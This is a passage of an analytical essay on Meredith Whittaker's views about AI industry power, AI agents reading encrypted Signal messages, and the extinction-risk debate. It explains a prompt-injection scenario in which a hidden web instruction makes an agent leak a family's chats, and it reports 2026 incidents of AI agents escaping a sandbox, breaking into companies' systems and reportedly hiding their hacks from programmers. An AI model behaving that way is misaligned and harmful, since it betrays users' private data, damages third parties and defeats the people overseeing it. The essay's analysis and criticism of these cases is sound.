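This is a good argument, but it shows no visible influence from Whittaker. Casper and his co-authors take the comparison with tobacco from the Abdallas, and their references include Crawford but not Whittaker. She would probably dislike being cited alongside some of the others, since she thinks that warnings of extinction also serve the industry.

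The link looks stronger at first at the FTC. In January 2025, its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff described how the cloud companies had gained shares of revenue and some say over the developers, who had to spend much of the investment on their partners' computers. They warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch and for rivals to get computing power and skilled staff. That June, AI Now reported that OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, plus more than $1 billion a year for services.

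The report supports Whittaker's argument that OpenAI doesn't prove the market is open to competition, since OpenAI was renting its computers from an incumbent. But the report is poor evidence of her influence, because the FTC opened the inquiry in January 2024, sixteen months after she had left, and antitrust was Khan's own field. The AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) had described computing power as "profoundly monopolized at key points in the supply chain". That resembles both the FTC's concern and Whittaker's essay, but any antitrust lawyer looking at the same market might have said it.

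### Why Whittaker calls AI agents a backdoor

At Signal, Whittaker's argument about data became a practical concern. She calls AI agents a backdoor into encrypted messages.

A family uses a Signal group to plan a grandmother's birthday. The messages mention her heart medication, a cousin's debts, the address and the budget. Signal encrypts each message on the sender's phone, and only the phones in the group can decrypt it. Then the father asks an AI agent to buy a present and order the food. To do this well, the agent has to read the decrypted messages on his phone. It probably sends that text to a model on a company's servers. It also needs his calendar, browser and credit card.

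The encryption protected the messages on their way between phones, and nobody has broken it. A backdoor, in the strict sense, is a hidden way in that someone builds on purpose, but here the father openly gave access to the messages himself. The cousin never agreed to this, yet details of his debts are now on the servers of a company he never dealt with, and nothing he does on his own phone can prevent it.

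Engineers have several replies. The simplest is to narrow the agent's permissions, so that the father gives it a shopping list and a spending limit, and it has no access to the group. This works, but it removes most of an agent's appeal, and people in a hurry tend to approve any permission request.

Another option is to run the model on the phone, so that the messages never leave it. But phones can only run smaller models, and a new copy of private messages is a risk wherever it is stored. Microsoft's Recall feature regularly takes screenshots and stores them on the user's computer, and in May 2025 Signal began blocking it from capturing the Windows version of its app.

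Encrypted AI services are the most ambitious reply. Moxie Marlinspike, who built Signal, now runs one called Confer. Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, reports him saying that only users can read their chats. Services like this generally process the text in a sealed part of a server's hardware. Users therefore have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken into such hardware.

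Encryption also doesn't prevent prompt injection, which Mitra and colleagues describe. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, and a language model follows them as if they came from its user. If the family's agent visits a dishonest shop's website, a hidden instruction could make it paste the group's messages into the order form. Narrow permissions limit that damage better than encryption does.

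Marlinspike objects to how AI companies look for misuse. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, published in November 2026, he said that they score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst cases to human reviewers. He called the result "a machinery of mass surveillance" larger and more efficient than any before it. He would have companies monitor their general models instead of users, with narrow models that each look for one kind of bad behaviour.

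That would help with a model that misbehaves on its own, but less with a person who uses an obedient model to plan a crime, which is the main reason companies give for reading chats. Mitra and colleagues make a similar point about search engines, whose operators can check the logs afterwards for harmful requests that their filters missed.

Nothing suggests that Marlinspike got this charge from Whittaker, though it sounds like hers because both see a system for collecting private data where others see a useful service. He had worked on encryption for years and ran Signal until early 2022, months before she became its president. If either taught the other to worry about who can read a message, Marlinspike more likely taught Whittaker.

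## Her dispute with the AI-safety mainstream

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in the spring of 2023 and warned that AI could outsmart people and destroy them. Whittaker answered within days. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called his round of interviews a "redemption tour" and said he had not shown up when Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team and lost their jobs there, were taking real risks. Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker was stunned that anyone would say this about harms that already fall on Black people, women and disabled people. She also saw no evidence that large AI models were conscious, and pointed out that people could still unplug the servers.

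### What Whittaker claims

Whittaker makes her best argument in the Slate interview quoted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She said AI already threatens or damages the lives of many people with little power. She had in mind people like Tammy Dobbs, whose home care was cut by an Arkansas algorithm. Counting a danger as existential only when it also reaches the most privileged people implies that the danger to everyone else doesn't matter until then. Whittaker called this a way of "sitting on our hands while these harms play out".

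One could accept all of that and still think AI might kill everyone. But Whittaker also makes three factual claims, any of which could be true without the others. She says there is no scientific basis for warnings of existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. She says the warnings serve AI companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are and by encouraging rules that favor the firms already in the lead. She also says the warnings draw attention away from harms that are already happening.

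She made the point about companies from the start. On a panel transcribed in *The Futurist Summit*, she called ChatGPT "a very expensive advertisement". In June 2023, a week after more than 350 executives joined researchers in publicly warning about extinction, Malay Mail (2023) reported her view that the industry risked having too much influence over AI rules. She expected meaningful regulation to come from the people most at risk, once they had built enough power to demand it.

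Many people share this position, and some held it before Whittaker. In March 2023, more than a month before her interviews, Gebru, Mitchell and two co-authors made a similar argument in response to a call for a six-month pause in AI development. Gebru was still making that argument in November 2026, when Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, asked whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme for seizing resources and power. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and AI weapons. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball blames the industry itself for the extinction story and urges people to challenge it.

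Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, makes a more technical version of the critique. The AI Now Institute says that in WIRED in November 2026 she separated real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and pointed to the existing field of risk assessment. Engineers in that field typically name a hazard, trace the steps by which it could hurt someone, and look for evidence about each step. It is fair to ask anyone who predicts extinction for the same analysis, and more useful than arguing about motives, because they can try to provide it.

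### The safety researchers' case

Safety researchers reply that a warning can be true whatever the speaker's motive. A vaccine maker, for example, profits from fear of a disease, but the disease may still be dangerous.

Their argument doesn't depend on consciousness either, as Scientific American's *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous* makes clear. Developers train AI systems by rewarding results, and they can't specify exactly what they want. A system may therefore learn a goal that matches theirs in training but differs later. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computers, more money and no interruptions, so a capable enough system would have reason to seek these things and to hide its actions from people who might stop it. If it became much better than people at planning and persuasion, they might not be able to stop it. Every step of this argument is open to dispute.

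Many of the people who make this argument have no product to sell. Doyle lists some who left AI companies, including Hinton, Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma. Leike quit OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", but stayed in the industry and joined Anthropic. Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 and planned to study poetry. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, is a university professor. The 20 people interviewed for Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Bengio among them, remained committed to their cause while policymakers seemed to be losing interest in it.

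### Torres's third position

The philosopher Émile Torres distrusts the companies as much as Whittaker does and also thinks they might get everyone killed. With Gebru, Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of futurist ideologies that they consider influential in Silicon Valley. In *AI Almost Started World War III with China*, Torres (2026) argues that even if the companies built a "safe" superintelligence, the most likely result would be that humans lost power and eventually died out. Torres wants all the companies shut down now.

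The title refers to a CNN report about false intelligence, partly generated by AI, that a Chinese ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed US personnel were preparing to board the ship. Officials had relied on a system that was wrong; no AI system was pursuing a goal of its own. AI Now was writing about this sort of failure in 2018, but this one might have started a war. Cases like this make it harder to sort AI's dangers into present harms and speculative catastrophes.

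Torres also shows that the dispute has more than two sides, since people can share Whittaker's view of who holds power without sharing her view of what the technology might do. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, says that the debate in general has more than two sides.

### Is there a scientific basis?

Nobody has a scientific way to calculate the chance that AI will kill everyone. The estimates in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) range from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to the AI scientist Yann LeCun's "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton put it at 10% to 20% and said that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". Wright makes the same complaint at more length in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (2026).

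Whittaker is right that the probability estimates are badly supported. But a badly supported estimate of 10% doesn't show that the risk is 0%. A better test is whether AI systems have begun to behave as the safety researchers predict.

Until recently, there was little sign outside experiments of AI escaping human control. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that most experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims that humanity was in imminent danger.

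A series of incidents followed, which Torres collects from news reports. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a faulty sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini each broke into three organisations' systems. OpenAI agents also tried to breach four targets unprompted. By late September, companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, though the loose definition covered any step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic.

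AI Now regards such failures as negligence. Boyan Milanov, an AI Now researcher, told the *New York Times* in October that companies were responsible for failing to implement standard cybersecurity protocols. The Hugging Face case supports his view, since OpenAI had removed the agents' guardrails and built the sandbox badly. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* also want tighter oversight without panic.

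Negligence is a good answer to the question of who should pay. It answers the safety researchers less well, because it explains how the agents got out but not why they attacked anyone. A better sandbox would have contained that behaviour without removing it. The incidents also weaken Whittaker's 2023 remark about unplugging the servers, since an agent that can break into other companies' computers may not stay on servers its owner can unplug.

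If the agents concealed what they did, it would be harder to blame negligence alone. Torres quotes an X post by the journalist David Sirota saying that OpenAI's agents were hiding their hacks from programmers. Hiding from people who might intervene is one of the steps in the safety researchers' argument. But a single post is weak evidence, and people in Khlaaf's field would ask how the agents hid the hacks and whether they did so to avoid being stopped.

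Whittaker's low opinion of what the technology can do has held up less well than the rest of her case. In June 2026 she told Bloomberg that chatbots "are not conscious beings", according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, and she may well be right. But that month she also described them as averaging what already exists, even though in May an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

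Averaging existing mathematics would not produce that result. Whittaker could fairly say that the chatbots most people use mainly rearrange familiar text. But she can argue that companies exaggerate only if the systems are weaker than advertised, and in mathematics, at least, they were stronger than most people expected.

Researchers writing in *The Lancet* in October 2026 named the malicious use of AI, alongside nuclear war, as a threat that could cause extinction this century, and rated the likelihood of both as low, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). Whittaker could accept this kind of warning more easily than one about rebellious machines, since it is about what people do with power.

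### What the companies asked for

In 2023 it was reasonable to suspect that the warnings about extinction from AI were an attempt to get favourable regulation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed that year's statement on the risk. According to the New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, he also supported government licences for makers of the largest models, and such licences can keep competitors out.

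OpenAI, by contrast, lobbied against some AI rules. Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* in June 2023 that the company had pressed European officials the year before not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as "high risk", the category with some of the AI Act's strictest duties. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California audit bill that was later vetoed, and said such rules belonged at the federal level. In 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict state laws on AI. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* described such groups in 2026 as seeking to minimise restrictions on the industry.

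Anthropic is a partial exception. It asked for changes to SB 1047 and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a milder California law that passed, and in 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does little to keep start-ups out, which weakens the argument that Anthropic is an incumbent asking for rules that suit it.

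Companies that warned of extinction generally did not welcome the laws that followed from the warning. The record better fits a narrower suspicion, that a company gives up nothing by supporting an international agency that doesn't exist and can still fight the bill in front of a legislature. Kate Brennan of AI Now made a more modest charge of this sort in November 2026, when she dismissed an essay by OpenAI's head of global affairs as a private company advocating policies "for its own benefit".

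### The Coxon row

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and in a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) he added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that executives and senior researchers toned down their fears for the press and expressed them more strongly in private. Coxon is only one witness, but if he is right, the companies were understating what their leaders believed, which is close to the opposite of Whittaker's charge.

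Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who had long expected gradual progress, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to work on that risk. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to "pace" the technology together, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected the extinction warning, and RNZ's *Why is everyone talking about AI and the end of the world?* (2026) reports that President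 Trump called anti-AI rhetoric "sick".

Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, suggested that the affair was a "psy op" prepared long in advance. Ough (2026) explains in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that Musk was replying to Parker Thayer, a researcher who saw a well-funded campaign to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Thayer had noticed that accounts concerned with extinction spread Coxon's posts in the first minutes. He also pointed out that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two large funders of such work, are investors in Anthropic.

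Some of this is true. Moskovitz and Tallinn have stakes in Anthropic, and safety groups run campaigns. The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported in April that they were recruiting online content creators. But people who agree with a post tend to share it quickly without any plot. The financial motive is also odd, because Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to ban superintelligence altogether, which would stop Anthropic from building what it is racing to build. Musk's own position is odder still, because he supported SB 1047 in 2024 and, according to Axios, estimates the chance of doom at around 20%.

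Like Whittaker, Musk and Thayer say that talk of extinction serves rich people with a stake in AI. But they fear heavy regulation, while she wants strict rules on companies, including Musk's, and more power for their workers. Nothing suggests they took the argument from her. Opponents of regulation had their own version by June 2023, when the investor Marc Andreessen compared AI executives who would profit from new rules to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. He took the comparison from an economic theory of the 1980s.

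### Do the warnings distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about its present effects on society, such as bias, and others about its benefits. Participants then said how much various risks worried them.

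The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it without reducing their worry about present harms. In every group, people worried much more about present harms than about extinction.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of Whittaker's claim, in which ordinary people have a fixed supply of worry and fear of extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, or about people whose time is limited, since a legislature can pass only so many bills and a research field can hold only so many conferences. According to Futurism, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci told AI researchers in a keynote that they might be having "the wrong nightmares". When someone objected that the risks she raised, such as chatbot addiction, were already known, she said she kept hearing people discuss mass unemployment versus extinction instead.

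Politics in 2026 shows little sign that talk of extinction has distracted people from AI's present harms. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centers before extinction became a mainstream subject. Six weeks after Coxon resigned, with extinction still in the news, Mamdani promised to press for the data center bill. Sanders called for a national pause on data centers before he proposed to ban superintelligence. The Illinois audit law, which doesn't cover welfare offices, may be the best candidate for a case of distraction, but nobody has shown that the state would otherwise have regulated them.

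### Who answers Whittaker

Journalists have treated Whittaker as a leading voice in this dispute since it began. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, used her keynote at a Berlin festival as his example of one of the extreme positions competing with the fear of extinction. Some academics now cite her, along with Shoshana Zuboff, who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism", when they call that fear an ideological distraction. These citations are better evidence of influence than any likeness between her views and Musk's. But she isn't always included among the prominent critics. NPR illustrated McQue's guide with six people, including Gebru and Hinton but not Whittaker.

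Safety researchers seldom seem to reply to her by name. Hinton's remark on CNN was about Gebru, and Coxon was denying an accusation that many people make. The two camps do meet, and in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) describes attending a conference on the dangers of advanced AI as a sceptic and finding friendly people with an unshakable belief in threats he considered imaginary. But Whittaker has done little to draw safety researchers into a technical argument. In the 2023 interviews, she said more about the people Hinton failed to support at Google than about why a capable system might resist being switched off.
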